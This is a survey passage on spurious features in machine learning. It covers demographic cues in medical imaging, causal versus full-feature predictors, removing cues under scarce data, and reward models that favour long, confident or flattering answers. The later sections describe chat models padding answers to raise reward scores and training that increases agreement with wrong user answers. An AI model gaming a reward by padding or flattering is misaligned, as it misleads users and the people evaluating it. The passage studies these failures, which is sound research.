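Together, these results suggest that broader training hasn't removed the problem, but they don't show how much of the problem comes from demographic shortcuts. Simple remedies may help somewhat. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that randomly altering the training images improved fairness and made race harder to detect from them.

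### Whether to keep a demographic cue

Removing demographic information can do harm when the groups really differ in risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease affects 2% of one group and 6% of another group of the same size, and that a certain X-ray pattern multiplies the odds of disease by ten. Doctors order a further test when the risk exceeds 30%.

| Patients with the pattern (invented figures) | Actual risk | Estimate without the group |
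|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk group | 17% | 29% |
| Higher-risk group | 39% | 29% |

A model that ignores the group recommends the further test for nobody with this pattern and so misses disease in the higher-risk group, while a model that uses the group recommends it for the right patients. Yang and colleagues accept this argument where the attribute is a cause of the disease, as sex is for breast cancer, and say a model should then rely on the attribute as much as its true effect warrants. In their experiments, for X-rays with no abnormality, the networks with the smallest fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, so the same score implied different risks for patients in different groups. Forcing error rates to be equal can also make a model worse for everyone.

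However, a difference in the records may not reflect a difference in disease. If doctors had missed half of the cases in the higher-risk group, the model would learn a risk of about 20% for patients with the pattern instead of 39%, and would recommend no further test. Doctors would go on missing those cases, and the new records would seem to confirm the low estimate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a group has poor outcomes because it received poor care, an accurate model predicts more poor outcomes, and doctors then withhold an effective treatment because they believe it is futile.

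Race can be related to disease through income or living conditions, but Yang and colleagues note that such relations vary between places and over time, so even a real difference may not last. They leave the choice to whoever deploys the model. There is a good case for keeping a cue when its effect is well understood and the records reflect the care that patients will receive. Sex meets both conditions for breast cancer, but a network's guess at a patient's race usually won't.

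A hospital that wants to use age, sex or its local disease rate can also enter them as separate inputs, so that doctors can see how much each one affects the prediction and correct it, as the pneumonia researchers could with asthma. The network could still infer the same facts from the image and count them twice, so the developers would still have to measure how much the network's features reveal about them.

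## What is lost when non-causal features are removed

Giving a model only the causes of what it predicts usually made predictions worse when researchers tried it on ordinary records about people, in new populations as well as familiar ones. A developer could adopt this policy to keep a model from relying on features such as hospital markers and chest drains. It would exclude drains because they don't cause collapsed lungs, just as it would exclude grass from a model that identifies cows because grass doesn't make an animal a cow. A mathematical result supports the policy by showing that, under certain assumptions, no other model performs better in the worst case.

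### The worst-case argument

Suppose a quantity *Y* has one cause, *X*₁, and one effect, *X*₂:

*Y* = *X*₁ + *e*

*X*₂ = *Y* + *u*

Here *e* and *u* are independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that uses only the cause predicts that *Y* equals *X*₁, with an average squared error of 1. The best model that uses both inputs predicts their average, with an error of 0.5.

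Now suppose that in a new population something sets the two inputs to arbitrary values *a*₁ and *a*₂, but leaves alone the process that turns *X*₁ into *Y*. A model that gives the inputs weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ then has an expected squared error of

1 + ((1 − *w*₁)*a*₁ − *w*₂*a*₂)²

Unless *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is 0, this error can grow without limit, depending on the values chosen. The cause-only model has those weights, so its error stays at 1.

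Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give the general version:

θ(causal) = arg min over θ of [ max over *Q* of E_*Q*[loss(*Y*, *f*_θ(*X*))] ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, and *Q* ranges over every population that someone could create by setting the features to chosen values. The right-hand side picks the parameters whose error is lowest in the worst of these populations. According to the equation, those are the parameters of the true causal mechanism. To apply this to a real change of population, a developer has to assume three things:

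- The features include every direct cause of the label.
- The mechanism that produces the label stays the same.
- The new population differs from the old one only through interventions on the features, which may be as large as you like.

The model with the lowest worst-case error may not be the best one under a mild shift. Suppose *X*₂ still follows *Y* in the new population but is measured *d* too high, perhaps because a laboratory changed its equipment. The two-input model's error rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + *d*²/4, so it stays below the cause-only model's error until *d* exceeds about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise in *X*₂. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations too, causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. The reversed colours in the coloured-digits example were also a strong shift.

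### Sixteen tests on records about people

Nastl and Hardt tested the policy on 16 tasks that use tables of personal records, such as predicting who is unemployed, who votes and which patients return to hospital. Each dataset covers several populations, so they could train models on some and test them on others. They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. For predicting diabetes, where the populations were racial groups, the sorting went like this:

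| Group | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | All causal features, plus any that plausibly affect the label, even if the label also affects them | Obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking, mental health |
| Anti-causal | The label almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, current health insurance |

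Diet is only arguably causal because people with diabetes often change what they eat to control their blood sugar. Of the 25 features, 4 were causal, 17 were arguably causal (including those 4), and 6 were anti-causal.

In a study of about 42,000 models trained with many different methods, models that used every feature were at least as accurate as models that used only causal features in all 16 tasks, after allowing for the margin of error. This held both in the population the models were trained on and in new ones. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. Accuracy also fell significantly less between populations in seven tasks when models used all features. It fell less for the causal models only when predicting hospital deaths, and only because those models gave every patient the same prediction.

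This result is partly due to how few features counted as causal. In the two tasks based on intensive-care records, only 5 of 7,491 did. A strict causal model therefore leaves out many probable causes along with the non-causes. The arguably causal features did better than the strictly causal ones in every task, again up to the margin of error. In 15 of the 16 tasks, their accuracy fell between populations by about as much as the accuracy of the full feature set.

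The anti-causal features give a more direct test. In the five tasks that had any, these features alone predicted no better in the old populations than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new populations. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new populations in all five tasks. This result, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding, is possible because a weak cue can change borderline predictions even when it can't change any prediction on its own. Suppose, as a made-up example, that high blood pressure triples the odds of diabetes. It would raise a 10% risk to 25%, and the prediction would still be "no diabetes". But if someone's other features already put the risk at 30%, high blood pressure would raise it to 56% and change the prediction.

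Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassified features could explain their results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random sets of features per task. The results held in every task but one, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. There, dropping the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy in new populations. This doesn't support causal models, because the skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

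On the eight tasks with enough data from different populations, five methods designed to find causal or stable relations, including one by Arjovsky and colleagues, never improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from data rarely found any. One listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

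Nastl and Hardt say these findings don't contradict the theory, but they dispute that its assumptions are realistic for data like these. A table of survey answers seldom includes every cause of the outcome, and the mechanism itself can vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California. The shifts may also be mild. If a new population contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in both populations, the best predictor for the old population is also the best for the new one.

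Nastl and Hardt conclude that advocates of causal methods now have to produce real datasets where those methods work. That seems fair for tables of this kind, but none of the 16 tasks reverses a cue as the coloured digits do, or changes what people do with the prediction. They acknowledge that causal methods may be useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, the setting of the asthma rule.

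### Hidden causes that vary between populations

A model that uses only causal features can still fail if a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor, affects both those features and the label. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) argues that hidden confounders explain Nastl and Hardt's results. In one of its examples, predicting which American households receive food stamps, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who gets the benefit.

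Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model learns from two states of equal size:

| | State with strict rules | State with generous rules | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households with low incomes | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Low-income households receiving food stamps | 30% | 70% | 34% |
| Other households receiving food stamps | 10% | 50% | 46% |

In each state, a low income raises the chance of receiving food stamps by 20 percentage points. In the combined data, low-income households appear less likely to receive them, because most live in the strict state. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. A model trained only on income will learn the wrong direction for income's effect, even though income is a causal feature. In a third state with generous rules, it would predict 34% for low-income households when the true figure is 70%.

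A second feature, the amount each state spends on public libraries, happens to be high in the generous state and low in the strict one. Library spending neither causes nor results from a household's food stamps, but it is a useful proxy for the hidden confounder as long as it tracks which rules apply. A model that uses it would predict 70% in the third state if spending there is also high. But if a strict state spent heavily on libraries, the same model would predict 70% for low-income households when the truth is 30%, while the income-only model would be wrong by only 4 points.

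Reddy and colleagues ran a similar simulation. Ordinary regression on the observed cause learned the wrong direction, and so did three methods designed to cope with distribution shift, including worst-group training. Adding a proxy for the hidden confounder reduced the error.

They also compared Nastl and Hardt's groups of features on eight of the real datasets. Average accuracy in the new populations was:

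| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Neural network | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
| Worst-group training | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |
| Arjovsky and colleagues' method | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |

Boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data, combine many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Their accuracy rose 7.08 points, from 69.92% to 77.00%, when they used all features instead of only the causal ones. Adding the arguably causal features accounted for 6.80 of those points, and adding the remaining features accounted for only 0.28. Adding those remaining features slightly reduced accuracy for the neural network and for worst-group training. The 7.08-point difference therefore mostly measures what a very strict definition of "cause" leaves out. The low scores in the last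 row are weak evidence against that method, because these averages come from five randomly chosen settings per method instead of tuned ones.

The theoretical part of the explanation has a problem. For a hidden confounder that affects both the features and the label, Reddy and colleagues derive

*I*(*Y*; *Ŷ*) = *I*(φ(*X*); *Y* | *E*) − *I*(φ(*X*); *Y* | *Ŷ*)

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The left side is how much the prediction *Ŷ* reveals about the label *Y*. The first term on the right is how much the model's features, φ(*X*), reveal about the label within a single population *E*, and the second is how much they reveal beyond the prediction. The paper concludes from this that a model should learn relations specific to each population instead of a single relation that holds everywhere.

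The equation can't be true in general. If a model predicts from income and loses none of its information, the last term is zero, and the equation implies that income carries as much information about food stamps in the combined data as within a state. In the example above, it carries about 0.011 bits in the combined data and 0.013 within a state. The proof relies on two inequalities that bound the same difference from opposite sides, so both hold only when the difference is zero. Reddy and colleagues' conference slides repeat the equation. The food-stamp example shows that the case for proxies doesn't depend on the equation.

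Their evidence that real datasets contain hidden confounders is also indirect. They found that the features, the labels and the relations between them all differ across populations. A changing confounder would produce those differences, but so would a change in the mechanism itself. Seven of the eight estimates of how much the population reveals about the label, once the features are known, also can't be right. They are close to 2, but nothing can reveal more than 1 bit about a yes-or-no label. Hidden confounding remains a plausible explanation for why extra features help, but these measurements don't establish it.

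### Removing a cue when training data are scarce

Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the remaining features determine the label exactly. This is surprising because the usual explanations don't apply in that case. Fereshte Khani describes two of these explanations in a summary for the Stanford AI Lab. The core features may be too noisy, as in a blurred photograph, or removing the spurious feature may damage them, as when hiding a weightlifter's gender also hides the weights.

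Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, give an example with two core features, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and one spurious feature, *s*:

*y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂

*s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂

The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. It contains no information about how *z*₂ affects *y*. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly, and the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent tends to find when a model has more weights than data.

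Without the spurious feature, the model gives *z*₁ a weight of 2 and *z*₂ a weight of 0. With it, the model can share the work. If *s* gets weight *w*, then *z*₁ needs weight 2 − *w*, and the sum of squares (2 − *w*)² + *w*² is smallest at *w* = 1. The prediction is then

*ŷ* = *z*₁ + *s* = 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂

The model that uses *s* has in effect given *z*₂ a weight of α, although *z*₂ was zero in its only training example. The true weight is 2. If *z*₂ is 1 in a new example, the squared errors are:

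| α | Without the spurious feature | With it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 |

Removing the spurious feature therefore increases the error when α is between 0 and 4 and *z*₂ varies in the new population. Outside that range, removing it reduces the error. The training example is the same in every row, so the training data cannot show which case applies.

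Removing a spurious feature can also help one group and harm another. In a version with three core features, each with a true weight of 2, the spurious feature is *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃. After the same single training example, the model that uses the spurious feature effectively gives *z*₂ the correct weight of 2 and *z*₃ a weight of −2. The model without it gives both a weight of 0. Removal therefore harms people who differ mainly in *z*₂ and helps those who differ mainly in *z*₃.

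Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can raise or lower the error, depending on whether the feature and the label are related in the same way in the directions that the training data cover and in those they don't. Both outcomes are possible even when the data are balanced so that the feature and the label are independent in both training and test data.

They then tested neural networks on CelebA, the celebrity photographs, with 1,000 labelled pictures. The task was to recognise whether a person wears lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person wears earrings, which the network received as a separate yes-or-no input. Accuracy by group was:

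| Group | Share of people | With the earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by only one point, but it rose by 26 points for people who wear only earrings and fell by 11 for people who wear both. These changes probably understate the effect of removing the cue, because the network could still detect earrings in the photograph after the input was removed.

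When Khani and Liang removed words such as "gay" and "Chinese" from a filter for toxic comments, average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The rate at which the filter recognised harmless comments also varied less between identity terms, with the largest gap falling from 20.5 points to 1.8. For comments containing "gay", the filter became 19 points more accurate on harmless ones and 40 points less accurate on toxic ones. A site using this filter would silence fewer gay users but leave up more abuse aimed at them. Part of the lost accuracy reflects mistaken labels, because the human raters had sometimes labelled a comment toxic merely for calling someone gay.

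Removing one cue can also make a network rely more on another. In the lipstick task, a network that received both hair colour and earrings correctly classified 37.0% of people who wore only earrings. Without hair colour, it relied more on earrings, and its accuracy on them fell to 33.3%. This resembles blocking in reverse, since removing one cue leaves more for the network to learn from the other.

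More varied data reduce the problem because they show how the core features behave. In a task with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious digit shrank as the number of training examples grew. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a second model on them without that input. The second model's average accuracy was 83.2%, almost the same as the first's, and it correctly classified 58.7% of people who wore only earrings. The method worked less well for toxic comments, where accuracy recovered only to 89.6%.

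### Re-learning an unstable cue without labels

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* also trains one model on another's answers, but uses the stable features to learn what a spurious cue means in a new population. The method is called Stable Feature Boosting. A stable feature need not be a cause, since an effect of the label can also be stable. The method works as follows:

1. On the training populations, learn a predictor that uses only stable features, and separately extract unstable features that add information.
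2. Calibrate the stable predictor.
3. Collect unlabelled examples from the new population and let the stable predictor label them.
4. Estimate how often those labels are right. Calibration makes this possible without true labels, because the predictor's confidence reveals its accuracy.
5. Train a new classifier to predict these labels from the unstable features alone.
6. Correct its probabilities for the mistakes in the labels.
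7. Combine the corrected probabilities with the stable predictor's.

Suppose that in a new country cows and camels are equally common, but 90% of cows stand on sand and 90% of camels on pasture. A stable predictor based on the animal's shape gives the right label to 80% of each. Of the animals on sand, it will label 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% as cows. If *a* and *b* are its accuracies on cows and camels, the correction is

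P(cow | sand) = (P(labelled "cow" | sand) + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1) = (0.74 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 90%

The method has recovered the true figure without using any true labels. Sand is now a better guide than the shape predictor used to train the classifier on it. The method combines the two predictions by multiplying their odds, and also divides by the overall odds if the animals are not equally common. If shape alone gives an animal on sand a 20% chance of being a cow, the combined prediction is 69%.

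The correction works because the stable predictor makes mistakes equally often on sand and on pasture. Formally, the stable and unstable features must be complementary, meaning independent given the label and the population:

*X*(stable) ⊥ *X*(unstable) | *Y*, *E*

Without some such condition, the task may be impossible. Eastwood and colleagues give an example in which both features are independent coin flips. In one population, the label is 1 when both coins show heads. In another, it is 1 when the stable coin shows heads and the unstable one shows tails. The unlabelled data look identical in both populations, and the stable coin predicts the label equally well, but the unstable coin's relationship to the label is reversed. No method could determine from these data which population they came from.

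Chest drains could easily violate the condition. If doctors insert drains mainly for large lung collapses, which are also the easiest to see, a stable predictor will miss a larger share of collapses in patients without drains. The new classifier will then learn to underestimate these patients' risk of a collapsed lung.

Average accuracy in the new populations was:

| Test | Ordinary training | Stable features only | Stable Feature Boosting |
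|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 27.9% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
| Artificial data that meet the condition | 9.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Artificial data that break it | 11.6% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| Photographs | 93.0% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Art | 79.3% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| Cartoons | 74.3% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Sketches | 65.4% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

On the coloured digits, the method came close to the 89.9% reached by a model trained on true labels from the new population. The last four rows come from a dataset that shows the same kinds of object in four styles, where each model is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Re-learning the unstable features added about 2 to 3 points on this dataset. The method also worked on the artificial data that violate the independence condition, so the condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that those data may violate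 it only weakly in the new population.

The method didn't help on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, where all the methods performed similarly once properly tuned. Reddy and colleagues consider this consistent with Nastl and Hardt's findings.

The hardest requirement to meet is a stable, calibrated predictor. If the predictor's features have shifted, it will mislabel the new examples and the method will train on the wrong labels. If the predictor is only slightly better than chance, the method needs far more data. For example, when its labels are right 55% of the time for each class, the correction divides by 0.1, which multiplies any sampling error by ten. The developer also needs a batch of examples from one population, so the method can't be used for the first patient at a new hospital.

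Where these requirements hold, a developer could train a model on causes first and add effects later. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that a diabetes model based on causes such as age and genetics could learn to use glucose levels from unlabelled records, even if its training data never included them. That would recover much of what a cause-only model loses. But if the causes predict diabetes only weakly, as the few causal features in Nastl and Hardt's tasks often did, the model could need very many records to learn how glucose levels relate to diabetes.

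## Reward models that prefer longer answers

A cue can become less reliable because people take a model to a new hospital or country, or because another model learns to produce the cue. The second can happen when developers use a reward model's scores to train a chat model. The best-studied cue in that setting is the length of the answer.

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer in each pair is better. The reward model gives every answer a score, *R*, and training adjusts the scores so that this formula predicts people's choices as well as possible:

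P(people prefer answer 1) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

A lead of 1 point stands for a 73% chance that people prefer the answer, and a lead of 3 points for 95%.

The chat model then writes answers to new prompts, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty of strength β discourages the chat model from moving far from where it started. If this training works perfectly, the result is

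new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(*R* / β)

Longer answers often contain more information, so length can help predict what people prefer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets and found that the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs.

### Ranking answers and producing them

A reward model can rank ordinary answers perfectly and still give the highest score to the worst of the answers written to score well on it. In an invented example, people prefer the answer with more useful facts, while the reward model gives 1 point for each useful fact and 1 point for every 100 words.

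| Answer (invented figures) | Words | Useful facts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, existing | 50 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B, existing | 120 | 2 | 3.2 |
| C, existing | 200 | 3 | 5.0 |
| D, existing | 300 | 5 | 8.0 |
| E, existing | 350 | 4 | 7.5 |
| F, written for the score | 300 | 5 | 8.0 |
| G, written for the score | 700 | 4 | 11.0 |
| H, written for the score | 1,200 | 2 | 14.0 |

The reward model ranks all ten pairs of existing answers correctly, and length alone would get nine of them right. Among the three answers written to score highly, the reward model gets every pair wrong and puts H first. The scoring rule is the same for both sets, but a chat model has a limited supply of facts to add. Once it has used them all, it can raise the score only by padding the answer.

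Suppose the chat model initially writes F 999 times in 1,000 and H once. H scores 6 points more, so training multiplies its odds by exp(6/β). The trained model then writes H 29% of the time with β = 1, and 99% of the time with β = 0.5. Testing the reward model on the original chat model's answers would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because those answers hardly ever include H. Training on the reward model's scores changes the answers it is applied to, just as using the hospital models changed who got treatment.

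### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal and colleagues measured this on small language models from 2023, using three datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of long answers to questions, Stack contains upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was prompted to write better and worse replies. Length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The win rate is how often simulated judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

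| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
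| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. The 2.0% for WebGPT is uncertain because training lengthened the answers so much that few bins contained answers from both before and after. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the share was 15.1%. On Stack, the original answers were already close to the length limit, so writing more could raise scores less.

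The last row of the table shows the results of training with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length, instead of the reward model. This did about as well as the real reward model. The simulated judges were language models and may favour length, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced longer answers than training on length did, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Rewarding length while keeping the model close to its starting point may have taught it to write more descriptive answers.

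The reward models relied on length far more than the data justified. Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs and found that the reward models never reached high confidence on most of them. Where they did, they mostly scored the longer answer higher, even when it was the wrong choice. Length seems to have been the easier cue to learn, like the large circles that image networks relied on more than equally informative squares.

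Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. On WebGPT, it removed the reward model's correlation with length, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. On Stack, a chat model trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the original model and won 57% of comparisons with one trained in the standard way.

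### Length, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Longer answers tend to contain more information, so correlations in ordinary answers can't separate the effects of the two. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to change one property at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (agreeing too readily with the user) or vagueness. The language model first rewrote each answer to add the property, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both answers in the final pair were rewrites, so differences caused by rewriting itself should largely cancel out.

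Four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges disagreed with the majority choice of three people in an average of 39.4% of pairs, with 100 pairs of answers tested per property. For the reward models, disagreement exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness and was lowest on lists, which people also liked. The reward models didn't choose flattering answers more often than people did, but the general-purpose judges chose them about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

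Disagreement is a harsh measure when people have no clear preference. If people choose the flattering answer half the time for no consistent reason, no model can agree with them much more than half the time. Comparing how often models and people choose answers with a given property gives better evidence of bias, and the gap was large for jargon and vagueness.

Small imbalances in the training data may have started the problem. When only one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the five properties had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

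To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted property. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models now chose answers with these properties too rarely. This is unsurprising, since the property was always in the rejected answer in the added pairs and so predicted rejection perfectly. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed, but the test uses existing answers, so it can't measure what a chat model would learn from the corrected scores.

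### Reward models and judges in 2026

Several newer reward models make the opposite mistake and penalize long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer averaging about 171 words, and a correct answer padded to about 477 words. An older model did no better than chance at choosing the concise correct answer over the wrong one, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer.

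All five reward models also favoured confident answers. Given two versions of the same wrong answer, they preferred the one without "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence biases by removing the direction in a reward model's activations that separated, for example, padded answers from concise ones. This method was not effective against flattery, probably because no single direction represents it.

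Evidence about general-purpose model judges is mixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler and measured each judge's preference on a scale where 0 is neutral. Scores ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, which favoured the padded answers, to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured concise ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges on one benchmark, but warns against generalizing to other tasks or instructions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 judges it tested, though their bias towards an answer's position had almost disappeared. The three tests measure different things, so a low score on one doesn't show that a judge handles length well elsewhere.

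### What length penalties cost

A longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete. When *Judging the Judges* compared complete answers with truncated ones, all five judges correctly preferred the complete answer in 88–100% of cases. A length penalty applies to useful words as well as padding.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a length penalty during training. They trained a small Llama model on a leading reward model's scores, minus up to 8 points for every 100 tokens.

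| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers by a sixth, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. A plausible reason is that expressions of doubt make answers longer and reward models already score them poorly, so the penalty gave the chat model another incentive to drop them.

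Shortening answers could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had described a dispute and been judged at fault by other readers. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. Telling someone they are wrong seems to take more explanation. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on flattery.

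Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias, shifted it to another cue or went too far. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer, because the outcome also depends on what the chat model tends to write. In the invented example, a chat model that never wrote H could train on the scores for F and H without harm, and the reward model's results on A to E would not change.

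They found this gap in a published method that adjusts scores for length. Across all prompts in one benchmark, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a chat model's answers are compared with other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter answers higher scores on that benchmark, and all five gave longer answers higher scores on maths problems. The correction by Fein and colleagues worked better, since selecting answers with the corrected scores still improved results for four of the five reward models. A developer who wants to know whether a length correction works therefore has to optimize a chat model against the corrected scores, then check the accuracy, confidence, flattery and length of its answers.

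### Consistency training and the word "ambiance"

Another possible remedy is consistency training, which needs few or no human labels. It trains a model to give similar answers to related inputs or across several attempts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether it removes a spurious feature. They trained language models to rate restaurant reviews, using only positive reviews that mentioned "ambiance" and negative reviews that didn't. The models learned to treat the word as praise. On reviews that broke the pattern, they followed the cue 40.3% of the time on average.

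Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five, the model produced its own training labels, for instance by keeping an answer only if it gave the same one in another format. None of the five changed reliance on the cue by more than 4 points on average. The other two trained the model to respond the same way to prompts with and without a cue. Matching the outputs reduced reliance on the cue by 13.2 points, while matching the internal activations increased it by 9.5. Neither effect was statistically significant.

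The cue weakened in half of the 173 runs, so consistency training had no reliable effect in either direction. The largest models may be an exception, since the cue weakened in nine of their ten runs, but those runs covered only two versions of one model. A model that treats "ambiance" as praise may do so however the question is worded. Its answers would then already agree, leaving consistency training little to correct.

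Consistency training usually strengthened flattery. Africa and Mani trained models on maths problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right, so agreeing with the user always gave the correct answer. After this training, the models confirmed wrong answers 77.6% of the time on average, and consistency training reduced this rate in only a quarter of runs. Of two Llama models compared, the one without instruction tuning showed the increase, while the instruction-tuned one showed almost none. Training on the answers that a reward model scored highest also increased agreement with wrong answers in 18 of 20 runs, but only by 1.5 points on average.

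Consistency training may reduce a model's reliance on a cue without teaching it when the cue is useful. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested four methods on two small models answering multiple-choice questions. All four reduced the cue's effect on the models' answers, whether the cue was right or wrong. If the cue is right more often than the model would be without it, this training makes the model less accurate.
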